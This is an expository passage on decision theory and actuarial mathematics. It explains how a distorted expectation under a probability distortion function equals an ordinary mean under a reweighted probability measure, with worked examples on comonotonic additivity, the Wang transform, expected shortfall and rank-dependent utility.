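# How a distorted expectation can be written as an ordinary expectation under reweighted probabilities

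## Expectations, distortion functions and what makes an expectation nonlinear

The expectation of an uncertain quantity is its average value, with each possible value weighted by its probability. A distorted expectation is a variant of this average in which a function first alters the probabilities, so that a one-in-two chance may count as if it were one in four. Economists use distorted expectations to describe how people value gambles, and actuaries use them to set insurance premiums. The ordinary expectation of two gambles held together is the sum of their separate expectations, but this is not true of distorted expectations in general. The distorted expectation of any single gamble is still an ordinary average under some other set of probabilities.

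### Random variables and their means

A state is one of the ways things can turn out. For one toss of a coin, the states are heads and tails. An event is a set of states, and a probability measure, P, assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for the set of all states. P is additive, meaning that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A random variable, X, assigns a number to each state. Here the numbers are gains in money, so more is always better, and "random variable" and "gamble" mean the same thing.

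The expectation, or mean, of X, written E[X], is the sum of the payout in each state times the probability of that state. A gamble that pays 30 if a fair coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails has a mean of ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20.

Expectation is linear. For any two gambles X and Y and any constants a and b,

E[aX + bY] = aE[X] + bE[Y].

Doubling a gamble doubles its mean, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, however the gambles are related. Suppose X pays 30 if a fair coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails, while Y pays 10 on heads and 30 on tails. Each has a mean of 20. X and Y together pay a sure 40. Two copies of X pay 60 or 20, which is much riskier, but their mean is also 40.

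### The mean as a stack of layers

A mean can also be computed from the probabilities of receiving at least each amount, and distortion acts on this second form. Take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.2, 40 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.5. Its mean is 20 + 12 + 5 = 37. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, draws such a gamble as a row of columns, each as wide as an outcome's probability and as tall as its payout, so that the shaded area is the mean. He then turns the drawing on its side and flips it, which leaves the area unchanged. Amounts of money now run along the bottom, and the height of the graph above an amount x is the probability of receiving x or more.

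Insurers often sell cover for one slice of a loss, such as the part between 10,000 and 20,000. Wang (1996), in *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, treats a whole risk as a stack of such slices, each with its own price. A gamble on gains can be divided into slices in the same way. In the gamble above, the first 10 units are certain. The next 30 are paid only if the payout is 40 or 100, which has probability 0.5, and the last 60 only if it is 100, which has probability 0.2. Multiplying each slice's width by its probability and adding the results gives the expectation, 10 + 15 + 12 = 37.

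In general, for any X that is never negative,

E[X] = ∫₀^∞ P(X ≥ x) dx.

The integral is the area under the graph of P(X ≥ x) as x increases from zero. The formula holds because X is a sum of thin layers, one for each level x, and the layer at x contributes its thickness exactly when X reaches x. The mean of each layer is its thickness times the probability that X reaches it, and by linearity the mean of X is the sum of these means.

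### Distorting the layers

A distortion function, φ, is an increasing function from [0,1] to [0,1] with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. An impossible layer therefore stays impossible and a certain layer stays certain, while the probabilities in between may move. The distorted expectation of X, written D[X] here, is the layer formula with φ applied to each probability:

D[X] = ∫₀^∞ φ(P(X ≥ x)) dx.

When φ(p) = p, this is the ordinary mean. For the gamble with three outcomes, two other choices of φ give these results:

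| Layer | Chance of reaching it | Contribution to the mean | With φ(p) = p² | With φ(p) = 2p − p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 to 40 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 40 to 100 | 0.2 | 12 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| Total | | 37 | 19.9 | 54.1 |

A distorted expectation keeps many of the ordinary mean's properties. Ma, Wong and Zhang (2018), in *Time-Consistent Conditional Expectation under Probability Distortion*, list the main ones: a sure amount c has value c, multiplying a gamble by a positive constant multiplies its value by the same constant, and a gamble that pays at least as much as another in every state has at least as high a value. D[X] also depends only on the distribution of X, meaning the amounts it pays and their probabilities, not on the states in which it pays them. Wang adds that a sure bonus b raises the value by exactly b. The restriction to nonnegative gambles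 is therefore harmless when losses are bounded, since one can add a constant large enough to remove the losses, compute the value and subtract the constant.

Authors disagree about which end of the gamble to start from, and the choice affects how one reads φ. Here φ always acts on the probability of getting at least x. Quiggin (2022), in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, applies his function to probabilities accumulated from the worst outcome upward. The translation is easy. If φ works from the good end, the dual function

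ψ(p) = 1 − φ(1 − p)

works from the bad end, because φ(P(X ≥ x)) = 1 − ψ(P(X < x)). Wakker stresses that nothing empirical hangs on the choice: whatever preferences one version can model, the other can model too. Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, call the two functions "goodnews" and "badnews" weighting functions. The dual of p² is 2p − p². A one-in-two chance of the better of two outcomes gets weight ¼ from φ(p) = p², and a one-in-two chance of the worse one gets weight ¾ from the dual.

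Wang's random variables are insurance claims, so high values are bad, and his cautious distortion functions are concave, which raises the probability of large claims. A concave function applied to losses corresponds to a convex function applied to gains. For example, suppose someone owns 40 and will lose 10 or 30 on the toss of a fair coin. Wang's method with the function 2p − p² values the loss at 10 + 20 × ¾ = 25, which leaves 15. Measured as a gain, the same position pays 30 or 10, and φ(p) = p² also gives it a value of 10 + 20 × ¼ = 15.

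### Convex, concave and inverse-S

A convex φ, such as p², curves upward and lies on or below the diagonal φ(p) = p. No layer counts for more than its true probability, so D[X] never exceeds E[X]. With p², a layer with a probability of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of its contribution to the mean, while a layer with a probability of 0.1 keeps only one tenth, so high payouts are reduced the most proportionally. Diecidue and Wakker identify this shape with pessimism. In the extreme case, φ equals 0 for every p below 1, so only the certain layer counts and D[X] is the gamble's lowest payout. Wakker uses this function to describe a "super-pessimistic" person, although Ma and colleagues would exclude it because they require φ to be continuous and strictly increasing.

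A concave φ, such as 2p − p², lies on or above the diagonal and gives more weight to the high layers, which makes the expectation optimistic.

The inverse-S shape is concave for small probabilities and convex for larger ones, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. If φ(0.01) = 0.05 and φ(0.99) = 0.92, a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of 1,000 has a mean of 10 and a distorted expectation of 50. Under the same function, a person who owns 1,000 and has a 1% chance of losing all of it holds a gamble with a distorted expectation of 920, and so would pay up to 80 for insurance against an average loss of 10. One function thus accounts for buying both lottery tickets and insurance. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, gives much the same pair of examples, lottery tickets and rare accidents. Experimenters have often found this shape, though Diecidue and Wakker also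 cite studies with contrary findings.

### Why φ acts on the chance of at least x

A better gamble can rank below a worse one if we apply φ to the probability of each separate outcome, multiply by the payouts and add. Psychologists used this seemingly simpler method for decades.

The standard for "better" is stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if, for every amount, it has at least as high a chance of paying that amount or more. Distorted expectations respect this ordering. If P(X ≥ x) is at least P(Y ≥ x) for every x, then each layer of X contributes at least as much as the same layer of Y, because φ is increasing, so the distorted expectation of X is at least that of Y.

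A gamble that pays 10 or 11 at even odds dominates a sure 10. But applying φ(p) = p² to each outcome's probability separately values the gamble at ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 11 = 5.25, below the sure 10. The layer formula gives 10 + 1 × ¼ = 10.25. A function that inflates small probabilities errs in the opposite direction. Quiggin (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman has died*, gives the example of a gamble with many unlikely outcomes, all just below 1. Their weights add up to more than one, so the gamble is valued above a sure 1.

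Wakker traces the fault to the point where two outcomes become equal. Unequal outcomes are separate columns with widths φ(p₁) and φ(p₂), but equal outcomes form a single column of width φ(p₁ + p₂). Unless φ is linear, this width generally differs from φ(p₁) + φ(p₂), so the value jumps. Dividing all the weights by their total does not fix this. With φ(p) = p² and weights normalized this way, a gamble on 0 or 10 at even odds has a value of 5, but raising the payout from 10 to 11 in half of the winning cases lowers the value to 3.5.

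Preston and Baratta ran the first experiment on risky choice in 1948 and explained their results by weighted probabilities, as Wakker (2025) recounts in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*. Ward Edwards made the approach familiar to psychologists in the 1950s. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais attacked expected utility, the standard theory, in which people average the utilities of payouts using unaltered probabilities. The fault in the psychologists' approach drew little notice until Jagdish Handa published a model of the same kind in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1977, and ten readers wrote to the journal to object. One was John Quiggin, an Australian civil servant then working on an honours thesis. By his own account, he found the remedy in 1979, which was to transform cumulative probabilities, and he published it as *A theory of anticipated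 utility* (1982). Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, independently reached a similar formula by changing one axiom of expected utility so that it concerned mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, extended the approach to situations without known probabilities, using an integral that, as he later learned, the mathematician Gustave Choquet had introduced in the 1950s.

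### Two gambles on one coin

The layer formula preserves dominance but not additivity. The earlier fair coin, with φ(p) = p², gives an example. The gamble X pays 30 on heads and 10 on tails. Its first 10 units are certain and its next 20 have probability ½, so D[X] = 10 + 20 × ¼ = 15. The gamble Y pays 10 on heads and 30 on tails. It has the same distribution, so D[Y] = 15 too. X + Y always pays 40, so D[X + Y] = 40, but D[X] + D[Y] = 30.

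The difference of 10 comes from the upper layers. Each gamble has a risky layer of 20, whose value φ reduces from 10 to 5. In the combined holding, one gamble's upper layer pays exactly when the other's does not, so together they form a certain layer of 20, whose value φ does not change. With the concave function 2p − p², the discrepancy changes sign because each gamble is worth 25 and the pair is still worth 40.

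Ma and colleagues state the general case with a bet that pays 1 with probability p and a second bet that pays 1 whenever the first does not. The separate values are φ(p) and φ(1 − p), and the pair pays a sure 1, so additivity requires φ(p) + φ(1 − p) = 1. With an inverse-S function, this sum can be above or below 1, depending on p, but with a convex function it never exceeds 1. Wang proves that under a concave function on losses, the premium for two risks together never exceeds the sum of their separate premiums, however the risks depend on each other. In terms of gains, a convex φ never values two bets together below the sum of their separate values.

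The distorted expectation of a sum equals the sum of the distorted expectations when the gambles do not offset each other. Schmeidler calls two gambles comonotonic if there are no states s and t such that one gamble pays strictly more in s than in t while the other pays strictly more in t than in s. X and Y are not comonotonic, but X is comonotonic with a gamble Z that pays 50 on heads and nothing on tails. With φ(p) = p², Z has a value of 12.5, and X + Z, which pays 80 or 10, has a value of 10 + 70 × ¼ = 27.5, the sum of the values of X and Z. Galichon and Henry (2021) describe comonotonic gambles as paying their high and low returns in the same states, so combining them provides no hedge.

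Wang's proof divides the area under the graph into horizontal slices. At each probability level q, the width of the graph is the amount that the gamble reaches with probability q. For comonotonic gambles these widths add, because the states that are good for one are good for the other. Since φ changes only the weight on each level, and does so equally for both gambles and their sum, the distorted expectations add too.

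The distorted probabilities of events also fail to add, as the values do. Heads and tails each have φ(½) = ¼, which sum to ½ rather than 1. Mathematicians call a function of events such as φ(P(A)) a capacity. When φ is convex, the capacity is supermodular, meaning that for any events A and B, the distorted probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" sum to at least as much as those of A and B. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) gives a more general form of this result. For heads and tails, 1 + 0 exceeds ¼ + ¼.

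A capacity of this kind is not a probability measure, and an average under a probability measure is always additive. But 15 lies between 10 and 30, as an average must. How can a value that is not additive across gambles still be an ordinary average for each gamble?

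## How the weights become a probability distribution

The layer formula multiplies each slice of money by the distorted probability of reaching it and adds the results. Regrouping this sum by outcome gives each possible payout a weight. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution, and D[X] is the ordinary mean of X under it.

### Regrouping the layers

Suppose X can pay n different amounts, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, none of them negative, and let x₀ = 0. The layer between xₖ₋₁ and xₖ is xₖ − xₖ₋₁ thick, and X reaches it whenever it pays xₖ or more. The layer formula is then a finite sum:

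D[X] = Σₖ (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) φ(P(X ≥ xₖ)).

Each amount xₖ occurs twice, with a plus sign in the layer that ends at xₖ and a minus sign in the layer that starts there. Collecting the two terms gives

D[X] = Σₖ xₖqₖ, where qₖ = φ(P(X ≥ xₖ)) − φ(P(X ≥ xₖ₊₁)).

No outcome is higher than xₙ, so its weight is φ(P(X ≥ xₙ)). Ma and colleagues derive the weights this way. On a graph with money on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, the layers are vertical strips, and the regrouped terms are horizontal strips, each as wide as its outcome and as tall as that outcome's weight. Both sets of strips cover the same area.

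The weights are never negative, because φ is increasing and X is at least as likely to reach xₖ as the higher amount xₖ₊₁. They also sum to one. In q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ, every term cancels except the first, φ(P(X ≥ x₁)), which equals φ(1) = 1 because X is never below x₁.

Starting the sum at xₖ instead of x₁ gives the total weight on xₖ and everything above it, which is φ(P(X ≥ xₖ)). If Q_X denotes the new probability measure, then for every amount x,

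Q_X(X ≥ x) = φ(P(X ≥ x)).

The function φ converts the original probability that X is at least x into the new one, and D[X] is the ordinary mean of X under the new probabilities, computed with the layer formula.

Take a gamble that pays 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let φ(p) = p².

| Outcome | Probability p | Chance of at least this much | That chance squared | Weight q | Ratio q/p |
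|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The distorted expectation is 0.21 × 50 + 0.04 × 100 = 14.5, compared with a mean of 35. Summing by layers gives the same result, 50 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.04 = 14.5. With the concave function 2p − p², the weights on 0, 50 and 100 are 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, and the distorted expectation is 55.5.

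To reweight the individual states, we multiply each state's probability by the ratio in the last column for the outcome that X pays there. If the 0.5 chance of getting nothing consists of five states with probability 0.1 each, each probability rises to 0.15. The mean of the ratio under P is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1, and D[X] is the mean under P of X times the ratio.

Each ratio q/p is the slope of the straight line joining two points on the curve of φ, because the probability p is the horizontal distance between the points and q is the rise between them. A convex φ is steepest near 1 on the horizontal axis, where the worst outcomes lie, so those outcomes have the largest ratios.

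The amounts affect the weights only through their order. If the top prize in the example rises from 100 to 1,000, its weight stays at 0.04 and the value goes up to 50.5. If the prize instead falls to 20, below the middle outcome of 50, then 50 becomes the best outcome and its weight drops from 0.21 to 0.3² = 0.09, although its probability has not changed.

### From weights to a density

Now let X vary continuously, with a density ρ, so that the probability of X landing in a short interval around x is about ρ(x) times the interval's width. As the intervals shrink, the line joining two points on φ becomes a tangent, and the ratio q/p becomes the derivative φ′ at P(X ≥ x). Under Q_X, the density of X is therefore

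ρ(x) φ′(P(X ≥ x)).

Ma and colleagues prove this by integrating by parts. For a gamble that always pays between a and b, the first a units are certain, so

D[X] = a + ∫ₐᵇ φ(P(X ≥ x)) dx.

Integration by parts turns the integral into b φ(0) − a φ(1) − ∫ₐᵇ x d[φ(P(X ≥ x))]. The first two terms sum to −a, which cancels the a in front. Since P(X ≥ x) has derivative −ρ(x), the remaining term is ∫ₐᵇ x φ′(P(X ≥ x)) ρ(x) dx, the mean of X under the new density.

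The factor φ′ must have a mean of one under P, or the new density would not integrate to one. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) proves that the mean is one using ranks. Its random variable is the total return from a course of action, but the argument is general. Each state has an upper-tail rank U, the probability that X is at least as large as its value in that state. U is near 0 in the best states and near 1 in the worst. If no single value of X has positive probability, U is uniform on [0,1] whatever the distribution of X. This is because the states with U ≤ 0.1 are the best tenth and so have probability 0.1, and the same holds for every other fraction. The mean of φ′(U) is then the integral of φ′ from 0 to 1, which is φ(1) − φ(0) = 1.

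In this notation, D[X] = E[X φ′(U)]. Since φ′(U) has a mean of one, D[X] − E[X] is the covariance of X and φ′(U). A convex φ makes φ′(U) large when X is small, so the covariance is negative and pessimism lowers the value.

Suppose X is uniform on [0,1] and φ(p) = p². Then P(X ≥ x) = 1 − x and φ′(p) = 2p, so the new density is 2(1 − x). Payouts near 0 get about twice their ordinary weight, a payout of ½ keeps its ordinary weight, and payouts near 1 get almost none. The mean under this density is ⅓, compared with ½ under P. The layer formula also gives ⅓, as the integral of (1 − x)² from 0 to 1. The difference of −⅙ between the two means is the covariance of X with 2(1 − X).

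An inverse-S function is steep at both ends, so it gives more weight to both tails of the distribution and less to the middle. If φ(0.01) = 0.05 and φ(0.99) = 0.92, a 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 5%, and a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 8%.

### What some common distortions do to the distribution

For some choices of φ, Q_X is a distribution that one could describe without mentioning distortion at all.

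When φ(p) = pⁿ for a whole number n, Q_X is the distribution of the worst of n independent draws from X. The worst draw is at least x only if every draw is, which has probability P(X ≥ x)ⁿ. With two draws from the gamble on 0, 50 and 100, the worst draw is 100 with probability 0.2² = 0.04 and at least 50 with probability 0.5² = 0.25, as in the table. Likewise, ⅓ is the average of the lower of two uniform draws. Cherny and Filipović (2011), in *Concave Distortion Semigroups*, give the same interpretation of their function 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ, which acts on the distribution function and is therefore the dual of pⁿ. The function 2p − p² gives the distribution of the best of two draws, so the weight of 0.36 that it puts on 100 is the chance that at least one draw is 100.

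If φ(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), the best of two draws from Q_X has the original distribution of X. Under Q_X, the chance of getting less than x is the square root of the original chance, and taking the best of two draws squares that chance, which restores the original. When X is uniform, the new density is 1/(2√x), whose mean is ⅓, the same as with p². But with p², no state counts for more than twice its probability, whereas the square-root function multiplies the density by 5 at x = 0.01 and by 50 at x = 0.0001, and this factor grows without limit as x approaches 0.

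Cherny and Filipović observe that if the factor is bounded, every gamble with a finite mean also has a finite distorted expectation. If it is unbounded, there is no such guarantee for gambles with unbounded losses. Suppose the chance of losing more than y shrinks like y^(−1.5), which is fast enough for the mean to be finite. Its square root shrinks like y^(−0.75), which is too slow, so the distorted expectation under the square-root function is minus infinity.

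Q_X is itself a probability distribution, so one can distort it again. Squaring the tail probabilities twice turns each p into p⁴, which corresponds to taking the worst of four draws. The value of the gamble on 0, 50 and 100 falls from 14.5 after one squaring to about 3.2 after two. Cherny and Filipović study families of functions in which applying one member after another always gives a member of the family. In every such family except the trivial one that changes nothing, repeated distortion moves all the weight onto the worst outcome in the limit.

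Bank regulators and traders often measure risk by the average of the worst outcomes, called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. The average over the worst fraction α corresponds to a φ that is 0 for p up to 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. Its slope is 0 on the first part and 1/α on the second. The probabilities of states in the worst fraction α are therefore multiplied by 1/α, and all other states get probability zero, which is the same as conditioning P on X being in its worst fraction α. For X uniform on [0, 1] and α = 0.2, Q_X is uniform on [0, 0.2] and the distorted expectation is 0.1.

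The actuary Shaun Wang designed a function for pricing insurance and financial assets together. Wang (1999), in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, defines it with the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. For gains, the Wang transform is

φ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − λ).

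This distortion converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, subtracts λ, and converts the result back into a probability. With λ = 0.5, a probability of 0.5 becomes about 0.31.

Suppose X is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then P(X ≥ x) = Φ((μ − x)/σ). Applying Φ⁻¹ gives (μ − x)/σ, and subtracting λ gives (μ − λσ − x)/σ. So the distorted probability of getting at least x is Φ((μ − λσ − x)/σ), which is the tail probability of a normal variable with mean μ − λσ and the same σ. For example, a gamble with mean 100 and standard deviation 20 has a value of 90 when λ = 0.5. The reweighting factor φ′ is exp(−λz − λ²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations X is above its mean. With λ = 0.5, this factor is about 2.4 at two standard deviations below the mean and 0.32 at two above.

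*A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (Wang, 2002) interprets λ as the market price of risk, which is an asset's extra return per unit of risk. Suppose a share has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, while a riskless loan pays 3%. Setting the share's risk-adjusted return equal to the riskless return gives 8 − 20λ = 3, so λ = 0.25. For losses λ changes sign, so both sides of a transaction arrive at the same price.

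Stock prices are not normally distributed, but analysts commonly assume that their logarithms are. Under that assumption, Wang's function moves the mean of the logarithm by λσ. More generally, *Liquidity-free implied volatilities* (2021) verifies step by step that for any increasing function f of a normal X, the distorted distribution of f(X) is that of f applied to a normal variable with mean μ − λσ.

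The payoff of a call option is one such function of the share price. The option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a given date, and it pays the amount by which the share's price exceeds the fixed price, or nothing if it doesn't. Wang notes that distorting the distribution of the share price and averaging the option's payoffs under it gives the same value as working out the option's own distribution and distorting that. If λ is chosen so that the share's expected price under the distorted distribution, discounted at the riskless rate, equals its price today, the share's expected growth no longer affects the option's value, which matches the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973.

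The same check works for the gamble on 0, 50 and 100 with φ(p) = p². An option to buy it for 40 pays 0, 10 or 60. Its mean payoff under Q_X is 0.21 × 10 + 0.04 × 60 = 4.5. Summing over the option's layers gives the same value, 10 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.04 = 4.5.

### Why these weights and no others

Many probability measures give X the value 14.5. One puts weight 0.855 on 0 and 0.145 on 100, another puts 0.71 on 0 and 0.29 on 50, and any mixture of the two also works. Unlike the rest, Q_X also gives the right value to other gambles that depend on X.

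Let the gamble pay the square of X, so the payouts are 0, 2,500 and 10,000. Summing over the layers gives a distorted expectation of 2,500 × 0.25 + 7,500 × 0.04 = 925.

| Weights on 0, 50 and 100 | Mean of X | Mean of X² | Mean of the option to buy at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.21, 0.04 (Q_X) | 14.5 | 925 | 4.5 |
| 0.855, 0, 0.145 | 14.5 | 1,450 | 8.7 |
| 0.71, 0.29, 0 | 14.5 | 725 | 2.9 |
| Distorted expectation | 14.5 | 925 | 4.5 |

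Only Q_X matches the last row throughout. The reason is easiest to see with the simplest increasing functions of X, which are bets on a threshold. Choose an amount t, and consider the bet that pays 1 if X is at least t and nothing otherwise. It has a single layer, so its distorted expectation is φ(P(X ≥ t)). Its mean under any probability measure Q is Q(X ≥ t). A measure that values all of these bets correctly must therefore satisfy

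Q(X ≥ t) = φ(P(X ≥ t)) for every t.

Q_X is the only distribution of X with these tail probabilities. In the example, the weight on 100 must be 0.04 and the weights on 50 and 100 must sum to 0.25, so the weight on 50 is 0.21 and the weight on 0 is 0.75.

The same Q_X also works for every other increasing function of X. Let g be increasing and never negative, and let φ be continuous. For any level y, g(X) is at least y exactly when X clears some threshold, so the probability of that event under Q_X is φ applied to its probability under P. By the layer formula, integrating over all levels y shows that the mean of g(X) under Q_X equals D[g(X)]. Ma and colleagues make this the foundation of their theory because it means that D is linear on increasing functions of a single X, as long as they are not subtracted from one another. Those functions include the utility of X, if more money is always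 better.

Q_X can give the wrong distorted expectation for a decreasing function of X. Someone who has 100 and must pay out X is left with 100 − X, which is 100, 50 or 0. Its mean under Q_X is 85.5, but its distorted expectation is 50 × 0.8² + 50 × 0.5² = 44.5. The two differ because the good states for 100 − X are the bad states for X, so the weights have to change. The correct weights on the states where X pays 0, 50 and 100 are 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. These are the weights that 2p − p², the dual of p², assigns to X, so the payer treats X as costing 55.5.

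### Gambles that share a measure

The result for increasing functions of X extends to comonotonic gambles, meaning gambles that never rank two states in opposite ways. Suppose X and Z are comonotonic, and let S = X + Z. If S is larger in one state than in another, neither X nor Z can be smaller there, because the other would have to be larger and the two would rank the states in opposite ways. For the same reason, if S is the same in two states, X and Z each take the same value in both states. So X and Z are each increasing functions of S, and the expectation of each under Q_S equals its distorted expectation.

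D is therefore additive for comonotonic gambles, because D[X], D[Z] and D[X + Z] are all means under the same measure Q_S, and means under one measure add. Wang and Ziegel (2014), in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability*, use a uniform random variable in place of the sum (this is Ruodu Wang, not Shaun Wang). If no state has positive probability, any two comonotonic gambles can be written as increasing functions of the same uniform variable. Each state then has the same rank for both gambles, and so the same factor φ′.

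The weights come from the sum X + Z instead of from X alone because X may have ties that Z does not. Suppose three states are equally likely and φ(p) = p², which gives weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 to the best, middle and worst states. Let X pay 20, 20 and 5. Q_X gives tied states equal weight, so its weights are 2/9, 2/9 and 5/9, and D[X] is 105/9, or about 11.7. Let Z pay 25, 20 and 5 in the same states. Z is comonotonic with X, but its own weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so D[Z] is 110/9, or about 12.2. Applying Q_X to Z would give 115/9, or about 12.8. The sum pays 45, 40 and 10, so its weights are also 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which give the correct values for both X and Z.

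A sure payment is the extreme case. It pays the same amount in every state, so it is comonotonic with every gamble, and its expectation under any probability measure equals its distorted expectation.

With finitely many states, one can list all the measures that a given φ can produce. Each strict ranking of the states from best to worst has one set of weights, so three states have six rankings and at most six sets. Diecidue and Wakker describe the gambles that fit one ranking as a cone, within which the theory behaves exactly like expected utility with the decision weights as probabilities. A gamble with ties belongs to more than one cone, but its value is the same under each of the rankings it fits, because the tied states pay the same amount and only their combined weight counts.

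A fair coin has two cones, one for each ranking of its sides. With φ(p) = p², the better side gets weight ¼ and the worse side gets ¾. The earlier gamble X pays 30 on heads and 10 on tails, so its measure is (¼, ¾) on heads and tails, while Y pays 10 on heads and 30 on tails and has the measure (¾, ¼). The gamble that pays 50 on heads and nothing on tails also pays more on heads, so it has the same measure as X, and the value of their sum equals the sum of their values.

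Each distorted expectation is an ordinary average, and the values of X and Y fail to add only because their measures differ. Under the measure (¼, ¾), X has a mean of 15 and Y has a mean of 10 × ¼ + 30 × ¾ = 25, which add to 40, the value of the pair. The separate values add to only 30 because each gamble has its own measure, which assigns probability ¼ to whichever side of the coin pays more. No single probability measure could assign ¼ to both sides.

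### Ties, jumps, flat stretches and negative weights

Some authors apply φ to P(X > x) in the layer formula, and others apply it to P(X ≥ x). As *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) notes, these probabilities can differ only at atoms (points with positive probability), and there are at most countably many of them, so the choice does not change the area under the graph.

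The density formula can fail when X has atoms, because an atom covers a range of ranks. For the gamble on 0, 50 and 100, φ′(P(X ≥ x)) is 2, 1 and 0.4, and the mean of these factors under P is 1.38 instead of 1. Using P(X > x) gives 1, 0.4 and 0, with a mean of 0.62. The outcome 50 occupies every rank from 0.2 to 0.5, and the right factor is the average of φ′ over that range. This average is the rise of φ over the range divided by the range's width, which is the ratio q/p = 0.7. The finite formula and the density formula thus apply the same rule, the first to a range of ranks and the second to a single rank.

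Suppose we want the tail average over the worst 60% of outcomes of this gamble. The worst 50% pay nothing, and the remaining 10% must come from the 30% that pay 50. The weights on the three payoffs, from lowest to highest, are therefore 5/6, 1/6 and 0, and the tail average is about 8.3. Conditioning on X being at most 50 would give 18.75 instead, because it keeps 80% of the probability rather than 60%.

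If φ has a jump, Q_X may have no density. Let φ(p) be 0 for p below ½ and 1 from ½ upward. D[X] is then the largest amount that X reaches with probability at least ½, which is a median. When X is uniform on [0,1], Q_X puts all its weight on the payout ½. P gives that payout probability zero, so no reweighting of P can produce Q_X. The layer formula still holds, and D[X] is still a mean under some probability distribution. Value at risk, a standard measure in banking, is also a quantile, so the same is true of it.

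The value of φ at the jump can also matter. In the gamble on 0, 50 and 100, the chance of getting at least 50 is exactly ½, so the gamble's value is 50 if φ(½) = 1 and 0 if φ(½) = 0. Both numbers are medians, which Wang and Ziegel distinguish as the right and left quantiles. The claim that Q_X values every increasing function of X can fail there too. If X is uniform and φ(½) = 1, a bet that pays 1 when X exceeds ½ has a value of φ(½) = 1, but under Q_X, X never exceeds ½ and the bet's mean is 0. Yaari and Schmeidler avoid this by assuming a form of continuity, which, as Wang and Ziegel point out, excludes quantiles.

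A jump in φ at p = 1 is more serious. Let φ(p) = 0.9p for every p below 1, with φ(1) = 1. Q_X then keeps 90% of P and moves the other 10% onto the worst possible outcome, so the gamble on 0, 50 and 100 has a value of 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 0 = 31.5. A normal variable has no worst outcome, so its value would be minus infinity. Cherny and Filipović call this unacceptable because most distributions used in financial models have no lower limit either.

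A flat stretch in φ gives zero weight to outcomes that can happen. The average of the worst half uses a φ that is 0 up to ½, so in the gamble on 0, 50 and 100 the weights are 1, 0 and 0. The gamble's value is therefore 0, even though it pays something half the time, and raising the top prize to a million would not change that. The function p² has zero slope at p = 0 but no flat stretch, so every outcome with positive probability keeps some weight. If φ is strictly increasing, the same outcomes are possible under P and Q_X.

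The last case is a φ that decreases somewhere. It comes up naturally in finance, where investors often maximize the mean of a portfolio minus a penalty for variability. Lauzier, Lin and Wang (2023), in *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics*, consider the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two independent draws. One can compute it with the layer formula by using the function p − p² in place of φ. The mean minus η times the Gini deviation is then a distorted expectation with

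φ(p) = (1 − η)p + ηp².

For η = 1 this is p². The gamble on 0, 50 and 100 has a mean of 35 and a Gini deviation of 20.5, and subtracting gives 14.5, as before. So averaging the worse of two draws is the same calculation as subtracting the Gini deviation from the mean.

Lauzier and colleagues note that the preference stops being monotone when η exceeds 1. With η = 2, φ(0.5) is 0 and φ(0.2) is −0.12, so the weights on 0, 50 and 100 are 1, 0.12 and −0.12. They still sum to one, since the telescoping argument uses only φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. But the value is −6, which is below the lowest payout, 0, and raising the top prize from 100 to 200 lowers it to −18. No probability measure can give this value, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest payouts.

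## The weights as an attitude to rank: rank-dependent utility and Yaari's dual theory

Q_X is a probability measure, but people who value X by averaging under Q_X need not believe its probabilities. John Quiggin, Menahem Yaari, Enrico Diecidue and Peter Wakker interpret its weights as an attitude. Each weight measures how much an outcome matters to someone, given how it ranks among the gamble's other outcomes. A person can know that a coin is fair and still give more weight to the side that pays less.

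### Why a weight cannot depend on probability alone

Diecidue and Wakker start from a general formula in which a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome, U(x), by a decision weight and adding the results. U is an increasing function that measures how much the person values having the amount x. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and for now they may depend on anything about the gamble.

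The obvious way to distort probabilities is to let each weight depend only on the outcome's own probability p, so that it equals w(p) for some fixed function w. Diecidue and Wakker prove that this leaves no room for distortion. Take a gamble whose three outcomes have probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q. Its weights sum to one, so

w(p) + w(q) + w(1 − p − q) = 1.

A gamble with two outcomes, of probabilities p + q and 1 − p − q, gives

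w(p + q) + w(1 − p − q) = 1.

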